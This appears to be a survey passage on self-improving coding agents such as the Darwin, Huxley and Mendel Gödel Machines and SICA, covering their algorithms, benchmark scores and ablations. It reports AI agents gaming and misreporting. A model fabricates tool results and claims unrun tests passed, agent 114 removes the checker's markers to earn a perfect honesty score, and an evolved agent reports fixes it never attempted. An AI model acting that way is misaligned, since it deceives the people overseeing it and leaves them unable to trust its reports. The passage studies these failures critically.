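In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one answer is (7 − 8/8) × 4. Yin and colleagues studied this game separately because it makes the agent's changes easy to follow.

In one run, the agent began by asking a language model for the answers and tried six times to improve this method without success. It then replaced the method with a search algorithm. The new solver combines two of the numbers with one of the four operations and repeats this with the numbers that remain, until it reaches 24 or has tried every sequence. Four numbers allow at most 9,216 sequences, which a computer can check almost instantly, and the solver solved every puzzle.

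A fixed improver could have written the same search algorithm, unless its designers had limited it to editing prompts. Meta Agent Search, for example, has a fixed improver that writes agents as Python code. The run therefore shows the value of letting a model write any program more than the value of letting it rewrite its improver. The search algorithm also can't help the agent modify itself again, because it can only play the Game of 24.

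In other runs, the agent kept the language model and improved more gradually, from 4% to 78% in the example on the project page. Checking the model's answers with code added more than 10 points, and trying again with additional data added more than 15. In these runs the agent also changed its improvement code to collect more detailed error reports, keep better logs and try several optimizations in parallel. These are the paper's clearest examples of recursive changes, since better error reports could help with every later edit. Yin and colleagues don't measure whether later edits became more successful.

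The starting policy had a lasting effect. Yin and colleagues tried several, from a prompt designed to produce answers in the wrong format to Tree of Thoughts, an existing method in which the model explores several lines of reasoning. Runs with a poor start gained more but took longer, and none did better than Tree of Thoughts. Yin and colleagues conclude that the models of the time struggled to invent methods better than the best ones known. They wonder whether a program that keeps growing might become too complex for the agent to understand.

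### What has changed since

These experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they used. In July 2024, OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) announced a model that cost over 60% less than GPT-3.5 Turbo and scored 87.0% on MGSM without a self-modifying agent. OpenAI now describes MGSM and DROP as saturated, meaning that its newer models score too high for the tests to tell them apart. GPT-4o, which wrote the Gödel Agent's code, was the top-ranked model when it came out, but by mid-2026 Epoch AI placed it 169th of 248.

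The low scores therefore don't set a limit on what such an agent could do with a current model. STOP's results suggest that a stronger model would break its own code less often and find more useful changes. It would also gain less from a better scaffold on tests it can already pass without one.

Later work has tried to make the method more stable. Kakade, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Polaris*, adapted it to small language models by having the agent make small, checked patches to its code. In August 2026, *Meta^n* compared several self-improving agents on newer models, and the Gödel Agent solved none of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 test. The paper's explanation is that an agent that edits itself must leave some of its editing code unchanged to stay stable, which limits how many levels of self-improvement it can reach. Its proposed system keeps the editing operation fixed and applies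 it repeatedly to its own results.

The Gödel Agent has another weakness, which Zelikman and colleagues had already identified in STOP. STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad rewrite becomes the starting point for the next round. They suggested that keeping a population of improvers might be better.

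## The Darwin Gödel Machine: keeping an archive of self-modified agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps every version of its agent that can still edit code, and almost any of them can become the starting point for the next rewrite. A bad rewrite therefore wastes one attempt without spoiling later ones. Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI released the system in 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. "Darwin" refers to how the system produces variations of an agent, tests them and builds on the survivors.

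The archive also preserves ideas that don't raise scores right away. For example, a new version might score lower than its parent because its useful tool has a bug. A system that keeps only its best agent would discard this version. The DGM keeps it, and a later rewrite may fix the bug and produce an agent better than both. Researchers who study open-ended search call such versions stepping stones.

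### One round of the loop

The first agent is deliberately simple. It gives a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a command line and the clumsy whole-file editor described earlier. Each round has five steps.

The system first chooses a parent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then usually examines one task the parent failed. It reads the parent's code, the log of the attempt, the failed repair and the results of the benchmark's tests, then proposes one improvement to the agent in the style of a GitHub issue. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.

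The system then tests the child on 10 tasks, mainly to see whether it can still edit code. If the child does well enough, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140. The system adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score, and discards it otherwise.

The diagnosing model is given the benchmark's hidden tests, so it might pass the answers on to the coding agent. It is prompted to suggest changes that would help with any project, and the coding agent receives only the proposal. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign that an agent had memorised solutions.

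Rong He (2026) explains in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* that the SWE-bench version also sometimes replaces the failed task with a goal the designers wrote in advance, such as preventing empty repairs or handling conversations that exceed the model's limit. Edits made for these goals changed the score by 0.34 points on average, almost the same as the 0.33 points for edits based on o1's diagnosis.

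The agents can't change the diagnosis step, a limit that Zhang and colleagues later removed in their work on hyperagents.

### Choosing a parent

An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its score and on how many working children it already has. Its weight is:

w = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(α − α₀))) × 1/(1 + n), with λ = 10 and α₀ = 0.5

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is its number of working children. The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. It equals one half when α is at the midpoint α₀, which is 50%, and λ sets how steeply it rises. The second factor is 1 for an agent with no working children, one half for an agent with one, and so on. The probability of choosing an agent is its weight divided by the total weight of all agents.

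Suppose the archive contains only two agents. Agent A solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children. Agent B solves 40% and has none.

| | Sigmoid of score | Factor for children | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 27% |
| Agent B | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 73% |

The system would usually choose B, although A is better, because it has already tried A several times. If neither had any children, it would choose A 65% of the time. Once B has two working children, its weight drops to 0.090 and A becomes slightly more likely to be chosen.

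An agent that solves only 20% of the tasks, as the first one did, has a sigmoid of 0.047, about a tenth of A's. Because this isn't zero, the system can still return to a weak agent. It excludes only agents with a perfect score.

### What the system achieved and what it changed

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each benchmark. On SWE-bench, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On a sample of 50 Polyglot tasks, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, and on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%.

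The difference between 38.0% and 30.7% is probably partly due to luck. The system picked the winner by its score on the 50 tasks, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. The SWE-bench result was not checked on the full benchmark. It comes from 200 tasks that the system also used to rank its top agents. Of these, 153 are from one project, the web framework Django, and the rest are from two others.

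OpenHands, a leading open-source agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model. On Polyglot, the DGM's best agent did far better than Aider, a popular coding agent that people had been developing for over a year. Systems with newer models have since beaten these scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) cites a successor that reached 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and 93.3% on Polyglot.

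Six changes led from the first SWE-bench agent to the best one, in this order:

1. The agent checks its repair and tries again if the repair is empty or changes only test files.
2. The editor can show a chosen range of lines.
3. The editor can replace a piece of text, as long as it occurs exactly once in the file.
4. When the conversation gets too long for the model, the agent summarises the older part.
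5. The agent makes up to three repairs, runs the project's existing tests on each, and uses another model call to help pick the best.
6. Before each new attempt, the agent shows the model its earlier attempts and their test results. It now uses the extra model call only to break ties.

With the first three changes, the agent scored 40.5%, so they account for about two-thirds of the total gain. The details of the editor mattered a lot. Another agent kept the old editing command and added options for changing individual lines or words, which served much the same purpose, but it scored only 23.3%.

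The best Polyglot agent acquired similar abilities. It makes up to three attempts, runs tests after each and gives the model an analysis of the results. Its editor can also insert lines and undo an edit. These are standard techniques for human-designed coding agents, and the system found them without anyone specifying them.

The agent that scored highest on SWE-bench had two ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their own parents. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence for keeping weaker agents in the archive. Each agent took the tests only once, so some of the drops may just be noise, but a system that accepted only higher scores would still have rejected both ancestors.

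### SICA: always building on the best agent

At about the same time, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) introduced SICA, a system that always modifies its best agent so far. SICA also keeps an archive, but mainly as a record. The best agent reads the results of all earlier versions, proposes an improvement and edits the code, without a separate model to diagnose its failures.

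SICA's measure of "best" includes cost and speed. For each task, the agent's utility is:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

Costs above $10 count as $10. The system stops an attempt after 300 seconds and halves its utility. An agent that solves a task for $2 in 150 seconds gets a utility of 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825. The formula leaves some room for objective hacking, because an agent that gives up immediately and spends nothing gets 0.5, about the same as one that solves the task using nearly all the money and time.

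SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. The ninth new version scored 47%, but the thirteenth scored 27%, the fourteenth 53% and the last 51%. With only 50 tasks, some of these swings are probably due to chance, and 53% is the highest of 16 scores. The five-minute limit also lowered the first score. Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the early gain to faster and cheaper file editing.

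SICA started with a more elaborate agent than the DGM did. It had specialised sub-agents and an overseer, a model that checks every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck. But like the DGM, it began with a file editor that could only overwrite whole files, and soon wrote one that could make smaller changes. In round 9 it added a tool that finds where a piece of Python code is defined.

In a second experiment, SICA tried to improve at competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions but made little progress. The agent often just passed the question to o3-mini, a model trained for reasoning. By itself, o3-mini scored 87% on the mathematics and 79% on the science, while the starting agent averaged 76% across the two. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that extra code meant to encourage reasoning can interrupt a model that already reasons well.

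They also found that early ideas had a lasting influence. If the first versions focused on something unhelpful, such as storing open files, later proposals tended to be variations on it. The DGM's archive is meant to help with this by letting the system go back to an agent from before the unhelpful idea.

### Removing one part at a time

Zhang and colleagues ran three ablations to see what each part of the DGM contributed. In the first, the control described earlier, the initial agent made every modification. The second had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. The third kept the archive but always chose the best agent to modify, as SICA does.

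| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed modifier | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The full system gained 30 points on SWE-bench, and a version in which the agent making the modifications never improved gained 19. Repeated optimization by a fixed agent was therefore enough for almost two-thirds of the gain. Letting agents modify themselves was associated with the other 11 points. On Polyglot, the full system gained 24 points and the version with the fixed agent gained 14.

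The archive made a larger difference. Without it, the system gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. Much of the archive's value seems to come from being able to return to a good agent after a bad rewrite, since always choosing the best archived agent to modify raised the SWE-bench score from 23.0% to 39.7%. Sometimes choosing weaker agents as well was associated with another 10 points.

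That last benefit may be smaller than it looks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a later comparison in which the DGM scored 53.3% and SICA 50.0%.

The versions in the ablations also differed in cost. A full DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs with a fixed modifier or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. All had 80 rounds, but testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so runs that produced more working agents cost more. In the full system, about 41 of the new agents (51.3%) could still edit code, compared with about 26 (32.5%) for the fixed modifier, which gave the full system more chances to find a high scorer. In a comparison at equal cost, the fixed-modifier run would have continued until it had also cost $22,000.

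Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system only on Polyglot, where testing 60 tasks costs about $5. Three runs averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The system's success on Polyglot is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but these runs don't show how much scores would vary for the ablations, or for any version on SWE-bench.

### Better edits or more selection?

He used the DGM's public logs to examine the individual edits behind these scores. The average edit in the main SWE-bench run raised an agent's score by only 1.1 points. Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit let the agent solve about 7 that its parent had failed, but made it fail about 6 that its parent had solved.

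The logs also allow a test of whether the edits addressed the failures that prompted them. The system picks a failed task at random for o1 to examine, so an edit that addresses the cause of that failure should usually fix that task more often than the parent's other failed tasks. Across six runs, 12 of 145 modifications fixed the task o1 had examined, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The test had about a 90% chance of detecting an 8-percentage-point increase in the chance of fixing the chosen task.

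The diagnoses may still have been useful, because the prompt asks for a general improvement, and an edit that removes a cause common to all failures would help with all of them equally. In one run, o1 examined three different failures in two projects and each time proposed letting the editor change a range of lines. He's result does suggest that the particular failure had little influence on which tasks the new agent could solve.

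Small average gains can still produce a large rise if the system keeps building on the edits that happen to work. A simulation of the SWE-bench runs used edits that were as likely to hurt as to help, with an average effect of zero. It used the DGM's rules for choosing parents and the amount of variation found in the logs.

| Version | Actual best score | Simulated median | Middle 90% of simulations |
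|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50% | 51% | 37–65% |
| Fixed modifier | 39% | 44% | 31–59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23–27% |

Selection alone could therefore have produced all three results. The simulation can't show that it did, because its settings came from the same runs it was meant to explain. It does show how much the results could vary if someone repeated the experiment. The simulated ranges for the full system and the fixed modifier overlap so much that the 11-point difference between the two systems could easily be due to chance.

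In He's analysis, an edit's effect on the score also did not increase with the score of the agent making it. Self-modification had a clearer effect on the share of attempts that produced a working agent. In the SWE-bench run with a fixed modifier, this share fell from 42% in the first half to 23% in the second. When agents modified themselves, it rose from 43% to 55%. One possible reason is that the agents' files grew longer, and the fixed modifier had to rewrite each file in full while the newer agents could change a few lines. This benefit is recursive but limited, because even if every attempt succeeded, the system would produce only about 2.3 times as many working agents as at its initial rate of 43%.

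### Do the improvements transfer?

Changes that only exploit the quirks of one model or benchmark should stop helping when the model or benchmark changes. Zhang and colleagues first tested the winning agents with other models.

| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), used in the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
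| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, used in the run | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the changes helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet even more than the model used in the run. With the starting scaffold, this newer model did slightly worse than its predecessor, but with the evolved scaffold it did much better. The original scaffold had apparently limited its performance.

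The Polyglot agent's changes raised the Claude models' scores by just over one point, or about three of the 225 tasks, which could be noise. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent raised the score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly higher than the agent's score with o3-mini after 80 rounds of rewriting.

The Polyglot results also weaken the assumption that a better coding score means a better self-modifier. In that run, o3-mini attempted the test tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the agent's code. The best agent scored more than twice as high on Polyglot as the first agent when both used o3-mini, but hardly higher when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

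Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly matching the agent developed on Polyglot, so its changes must be useful well beyond the projects in SWE-bench. The agent developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from the initial agent's 20.0%. Polyglot tasks involve less searching through large projects, so the Polyglot run may have given less advantage to agents with better navigation and editing tools.

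Zhang and colleagues ran a version that developed its agents using only Polyglot's Python tasks. On the other languages, its best agent did about as well as the agent developed on all six languages, so the changes were not specific to Python.

### An agent that disabled its own checker

In long conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and an invented result as ordinary text instead of calling a tool. In one published log, it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained why they had been so fast, though it had never run them. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* points out that such a false log becomes part of the conversation, and the model later treats its changes as tested.

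Zhang and colleagues tried to get the DGM to solve this problem. They replaced the coding score with a score for honest tool use, averaged over three SWE-bench tasks. An agent could earn up to 1 point on each task for avoiding invented tool use. If it invented none, it could earn a second point for using real tools in every model call.

The researchers used special markers to detect invented tool use. The agent's code added a marker to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the model imitated such a log entry in its own text, it would copy the marker too, and the checker would find it there. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking code from them. The agents cheated more often when they could see this code.

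Over 150 rounds, two agents stood out. Agent 96 scored 1.67, the average an agent would get from 2 points on two tasks and 1 on the third. Its ancestors had first improved the record of which tools the agent had actually used, then tried several remedies, including deleting a claimed tool result from the model's text when no tool had run. This was progress, though the problem still occurred.

Agent 114 reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from the logs and recorded tool use in another format. The model could still invent tool results, but the checker could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues classify this as objective hacking.

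Hiding the checking code hadn't prevented this because the checker depended on markers that the agent's own code wrote, and the agent could edit that code. A system that returned its highest-scoring agent would have returned agent 114 instead of the more honest agent 96. The archive keeps every code change, so the researchers were able to discover the trick by reading the one that removed the markers.

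## The Huxley- and Mendel-Gödel Machines: choosing which agent to modify

The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA both use an agent's own test score in choosing whether to modify it next. This works only if agents that score well also tend to have descendants that score well. Wang and colleagues, a group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology that includes Schmidhuber, tested this assumption and found only a weak connection. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which appeared at ICLR 2026, rates an agent by its own results and those of its descendants. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM), a later system, keeps this method of choosing agents but changes the information an agent is given when it rewrites itself.

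### How well a score predicts descendants

Wang and colleagues ran the DGM, SICA and the HGM, then measured how well a prediction for each agent in the resulting trees correlated with the score of its best descendant. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no relationship. For the DGM and SICA, the prediction was the agent's own score. For the HGM, it was the combined success rate of the agent's descendants, excluding the branch that contained the best one so that its score wasn't part of the prediction.

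| System | Prediction based on | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| DGM | Agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| HGM | Its other descendants | 0.78 | 0.63 |

These figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without the weighting, the HGM's correlations are 0.51 and 0.87, so its lead over SICA on SWE-bench almost disappears.

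The search may also have raised the HGM's correlations. The HGM makes more modifications in families that are doing well, and the best of many noisy scores is usually higher than the best of a few. The prediction is also available only after an agent has descendants.

*Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, tested the assumption in another way. The team took four groups of four agents and used the same procedure to make three modified versions of each agent. The highest-scoring agent did not gain the most on average in any group, though high scorers also have less room to improve. The team then checked how often the selection rules of three existing systems would have picked the agent that gained most. The rules did worse than the 25% expected by chance on banking tasks, but picked that agent 56% and 60% of the time on coding tasks. Current scores may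 therefore be a better guide in coding than in other work.

### Clade metaproductivity

In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The biologist Julian Huxley, after whom the HGM is named, used the term in the 1950s. Wang and colleagues define an agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) as:

CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], over all agents a′ in the clade of a when the search ends

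U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and E is the expected value over the ways the search might go. CMP is therefore the expected score of the best member of the agent's family when the search ends. A mediocre agent has a high CMP if a few more modifications are likely to turn it into an excellent one.

Nobody can know this value during the search, so the HGM estimates it by adding up all the test results in the clade so far:

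estimated CMP(a) = successes in the clade / (successes + failures in the clade)

The estimate is an average, while CMP depends on the best agent, so a family with one excellent agent and many poor ones would get a low estimate. The HGM reduces this problem by giving more tests to agents that do well, so their results count for more in the average.

An agent can have a high CMP without being good at modifying itself. If its code contains a good file editor, its descendants will inherit the editor and score well, even if a fixed program makes all the later changes.

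### When CMP would reproduce the Gödel machine's choices

Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, anyone who knew the true CMP values could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. In this setting, the machine chooses between its current agent and one modified version of it. It then modifies the agent it kept and chooses again, and it can never return to an agent it has given up. The final agent must therefore come from the clade of the agent it keeps, so that agent's CMP is the expected score of the final agent. The machine keeps the agent with the higher CMP, or the current agent if the two are equal.

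The proof needs several assumptions:

- Only the final agent's score matters, with no rewards along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's chance of solving a task doesn't depend on when it tries or what happened before.
- The machine's axioms are complete and include full knowledge of the utility function.
- The machine knows in advance how many modifications it can make.
- Each modification costs the same.
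- Searching for proofs costs nothing.

These assumptions remove most of the difficulties of the original Gödel machine, which has a single lifetime and loses reward while it searches for proofs. The result also applies only to the true CMP, so it doesn't show how closely the HGM matches the Gödel machine's choices when the HGM estimates CMP from a few dozen tests.

### The algorithm

The DGM tests every new agent on a whole batch of tasks immediately after creating it. At each step, the HGM either creates a new agent or tests an existing one on one more task, so it can stop testing an agent that fails its first few tasks.

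The HGM creates a new agent whenever N^0.6 is at least as large as the number of agents in the tree, where N is the number of test results so far. After 100 tests, N^0.6 is about 15.8, so the HGM creates another agent if the tree has 15 or fewer. After 800 tests, it does so if the tree has 55 or fewer. The number of agents thus grows more slowly than the number of tests, and the average number of results per agent rises from about 6 after 100 tests to about 15 after 800.

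To choose a parent, the HGM draws a random number for each agent from a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is, given the results so far:

Beta(τ(1 + successes in the clade), τ(1 + failures in the clade))

The agent with the highest number becomes the parent. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high number even if its record is poor. As results accumulate, the distribution narrows around the agent's observed success rate. This method, called Thompson sampling, mostly picks the agents that look best but still tries uncertain ones. The factor τ, the total budget divided by the remaining budget, starts at 1 and grows, which narrows all the distributions and makes the choices less random towards the end.

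The HGM chooses which agent to test in the same way, but uses only each agent's own results. It then adds the new result to the clade totals of that agent and all its ancestors.

When the budget runs out, the HGM pessimistically estimates each agent's success rate from its results and returns the agent with the highest estimate. An agent that has solved two out of two tasks ranks below one that has solved 30 out of 40, because two successes could easily be luck.

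### An example with two agents

Suppose agents A and B have each attempted 10 tasks, and their descendants have attempted 60 in each case.

| | Own results | Descendants' results | Whole clade | Mean of Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 of 10 | 20 of 60 | 26 of 70 | 37.5% |
| Agent B | 5 of 10 | 36 of 60 | 41 of 70 | 58.3% |

SICA would choose A because A has the higher score. The DGM's formula would choose A 59% of the time if both had the same number of working children. The HGM, with τ at 1, draws from Beta(27, 45) for A and Beta(42, 30) for B, and B's draw is higher more than 99% of the time.

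If the HGM were choosing which of the two to test, it would use only their own results and pick A about two times in three. A is still slightly more likely to be the better agent, but B is the better one to modify.

### Results against the DGM and SICA

Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent and 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 modified the agents and the cheaper GPT-5 mini solved the tasks. On Polyglot, two sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder did the same jobs. The experiments cost about $5,000 in total.

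| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, the HGM solved 34 tasks and the DGM solved 32. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with a set of 59 tasks, which would make the HGM's lead two tasks there as well. Wang and colleagues report one score per system, so chance could explain both differences. SICA stopped making progress on SWE-bench after 360 tests because its prompts repeatedly became too long for the model.

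The difference in computing time is much larger, but it may have little to do with choosing better parents. All three systems had the same number of tests, but in the HGM, each processor starts a new step as soon as it finishes the last one, without waiting for the others.

Darzi and colleagues ran the HGM's selection rule twelve times with each combination of two models and two benchmarks, then scored the final agents on tasks not used in the search. On average, the rule beat a method that ranked proposed edits only by the parent's score, by 0.9 to 3.6 points. The comparison of the two rules isn't clean, though, because the methods created different numbers of agents. All methods had the same number of tests, but the other method used most of its tests for preparation and created only 24 agents in its main search, while the HGM's rule created 144 or 176.

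Darzi and colleagues also point out that, before the HGM tests a new agent, its distribution for that agent is the same whether the latest edit was good or useless. They built a method that predicts an edit's value from the parent's score and the text of the edit. It did slightly better than the HGM's rule in all four settings, by 0.1 to 2.7 points, while also creating only 24 agents in the main search.

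### The test with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite

In a larger experiment, Wang and colleagues used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests. The starting agent had only a command line. With GPT-5 mini, it solved 53.2% of the tasks, and the best agent solved 61.4%.

They then tested this agent on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and compared it with SWE-agent, a leading coding agent designed by people. Because 93 of these tasks are also in SWE-bench Verified, they reported results for the other 207 separately.

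| Agent and model | 207 new tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |

With GPT-5 mini, the HGM's agent solved 11 more of the new tasks than the starting agent, so its improvements extended beyond the tasks used in the search. It did about as well as SWE-agent, solving one more of the new tasks.

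Wang and colleagues base their claim of "human-level" agent design on the last two rows, since SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet had the best officially checked score in September 2025. But the agents in these rows use different models. It is also unclear how much of the 57.3% came from the HGM's changes without a score for the starting agent with GPT-5.

One of the changes they highlight shows why it helps to read the code as well as the scores. They describe an agent that makes several improvements in response to a single instruction. But its new function for resolving errors mostly writes messages such as "Would attempt to install Python module" and then reports that it has attempted a fix. According to the code comments, it skips the installation "to avoid side effects".

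### Better evidence for each edit

Other researchers have since built on the HGM's search. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) keeps the HGM's method of choosing parents but lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents. *HGM-Dual* (2026) changes only the step that creates new agents. It produces three children from each chosen parent and keeps the strongest.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the HGM's search. They argue that earlier systems give the agent too little evidence when it rewrites itself, usually the log of a single failed task. The agent may have failed because of a general weakness or because of something peculiar to that task. The analysis of the DGM's logs by He fits this view.

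The system is named after Gregor Mendel, who studied heredity by making controlled comparisons between plants. It has three types of edit:

- **Clonal mutation** uses one failed task, as in the HGM.
- **Reaction-norm mutation** compares the same agent's logs from two tasks, at least one of which it failed. In biology, a reaction norm describes how one genotype turns out in different environments.
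- **Cross-lineage hybridization** compares the logs of two agents from different branches on the same task. If one solved it, the other studies how and adapts the method to its own code. If both failed, the system edits the one from the higher-scoring branch.

When all three are possible, the system chooses clonal mutation 10% of the time and each of the others 45% of the time. The comparisons need no extra tests because the archive already contains the logs.

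### Why comparison narrows down the fault

Suppose an agent fails a task that depends on five parts of its code: file search, the editor, the test runner, the retry rule and the summariser. One of them is faulty. With only the log of this failure, a random guess has a 20% chance of finding the fault.

The agent then fails a second task, which uses the editor, the test runner and three parts that the first task didn't need. If the same fault caused both failures, it must be in the editor or the test runner, and a guess has a 50% chance of being right.

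A second agent can also help locate the fault. Suppose it solves the first task and, according to the logs, the two agents differ only in how they edit files and when they retry. The fault is then probably in the editor or the retry rule, so a guess between them again has a 50% chance of being right.

Liu and colleagues generalise this in a model where an agent has L parts and each task depends on k of them. If two failures have the same cause, the expected number of parts that could be to blame is 1 + (k − 1)²/(L − 1). With 100 parts and five per task, this is about 1.2, compared with five after a single failure.

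Comparison can also mislead. If file search caused the first failure and a time limit caused the second, the editor and the test runner would seem to be at fault even though both work. The advantage therefore depends on failures having a few recurring causes that the language model can recognise in the logs.

In a simulation, Liu and colleagues gave each agent 100 parts, of which 10 to 80 were initially faulty. An edit based on one failure had a 25% chance of fixing a fault. They varied the chance for comparative edits from the same 25% to twice that. The MGM did better than simulated versions of the HGM and the DGM whenever comparative edits had an advantage, and about the same as the HGM when they had none. The simulation shows that better edits would speed up the search, but Liu and colleagues assumed that comparison makes edits better.

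### Results and the tasks behind them

Liu and colleagues ran the main experiment with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model. The HGM and the MGM began with the same agent, and each had 200 tests and 24 modifications. The first two rows of the table show scores on the tasks used in the search. The other rows show how the resulting agents did on new benchmarks or with new models.

| Test | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
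|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, search tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified agents with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified agents with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

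The paper's main result is a rise from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot. The first figure comes from the search tasks, which again appear to number 59. The second comes from the full benchmark of 225 tasks, of which the final agent solved 210 after the search had ended. If it solved the same 55 search tasks as before, it also solved 155 of the 166 tasks not used in the search, or 93%. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to depend on having seen the tasks.

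It may depend on access to the tests, though. Liu and colleagues state that agents had no access to private tests or their results during the search. But the best Polyglot agent's main changes are to read the test files, copy the exact names and error messages they require, and run the task's test suite up to five times, correcting its code after each failure. If those files include the tests used for scoring, the agent gets feedback that the starting agent never used. Its score would then not be comparable with one-attempt results, or with the leaderboard scores Liu and colleagues compare it to, such as GPT-5's, which allow two attempts.

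With the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro in place of Qwen, the same agent solved 96.9% of the full benchmark, or 218 tasks. Liu and colleagues don't give DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score with the starting agent, so this result doesn't show how much the evolved code helped. They do give that baseline for SWE-bench Verified, where the MGM's code raised the same model's score by 30 points. The search had used the same SWE-bench Verified tasks, but with a different model.

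The strongest evidence of general improvement comes from SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, where both the tasks and the type of work were new. The MGM's agent solved 16 and 33 of 60 tasks, compared with 10 and 25 for the starting agent. The HGM's agent solved 8 and 26, so its large gain on Polyglot hardly transferred.

### Removing the new types of edit

Liu and colleagues repeated the Polyglot search without each type of comparison.

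| Types of edit | Score | Approximate tasks solved, of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| One failure only (HGM) | 77.9% | 46 |
| One failure, or two lineages | 79.7% | 47 |
| One failure, or several tasks | 74.6% | 44 |
| All three | 93.2% | 55 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that both comparisons matter, especially the one between lineages. But adding either comparison alone made almost no difference to the HGM's score, while adding both raised it by nine tasks. Under their model, each should help by itself. The two may work best together, or the full system's higher score may be due to chance. They acknowledge that the high cost limited how many times they could repeat the search.

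Another planned feature had no effect in these experiments. The system can give extra weight to tasks that some agent has already failed, so that different lineages attempt the same tasks more often, but the weight was set to 1, the same as for any other task.

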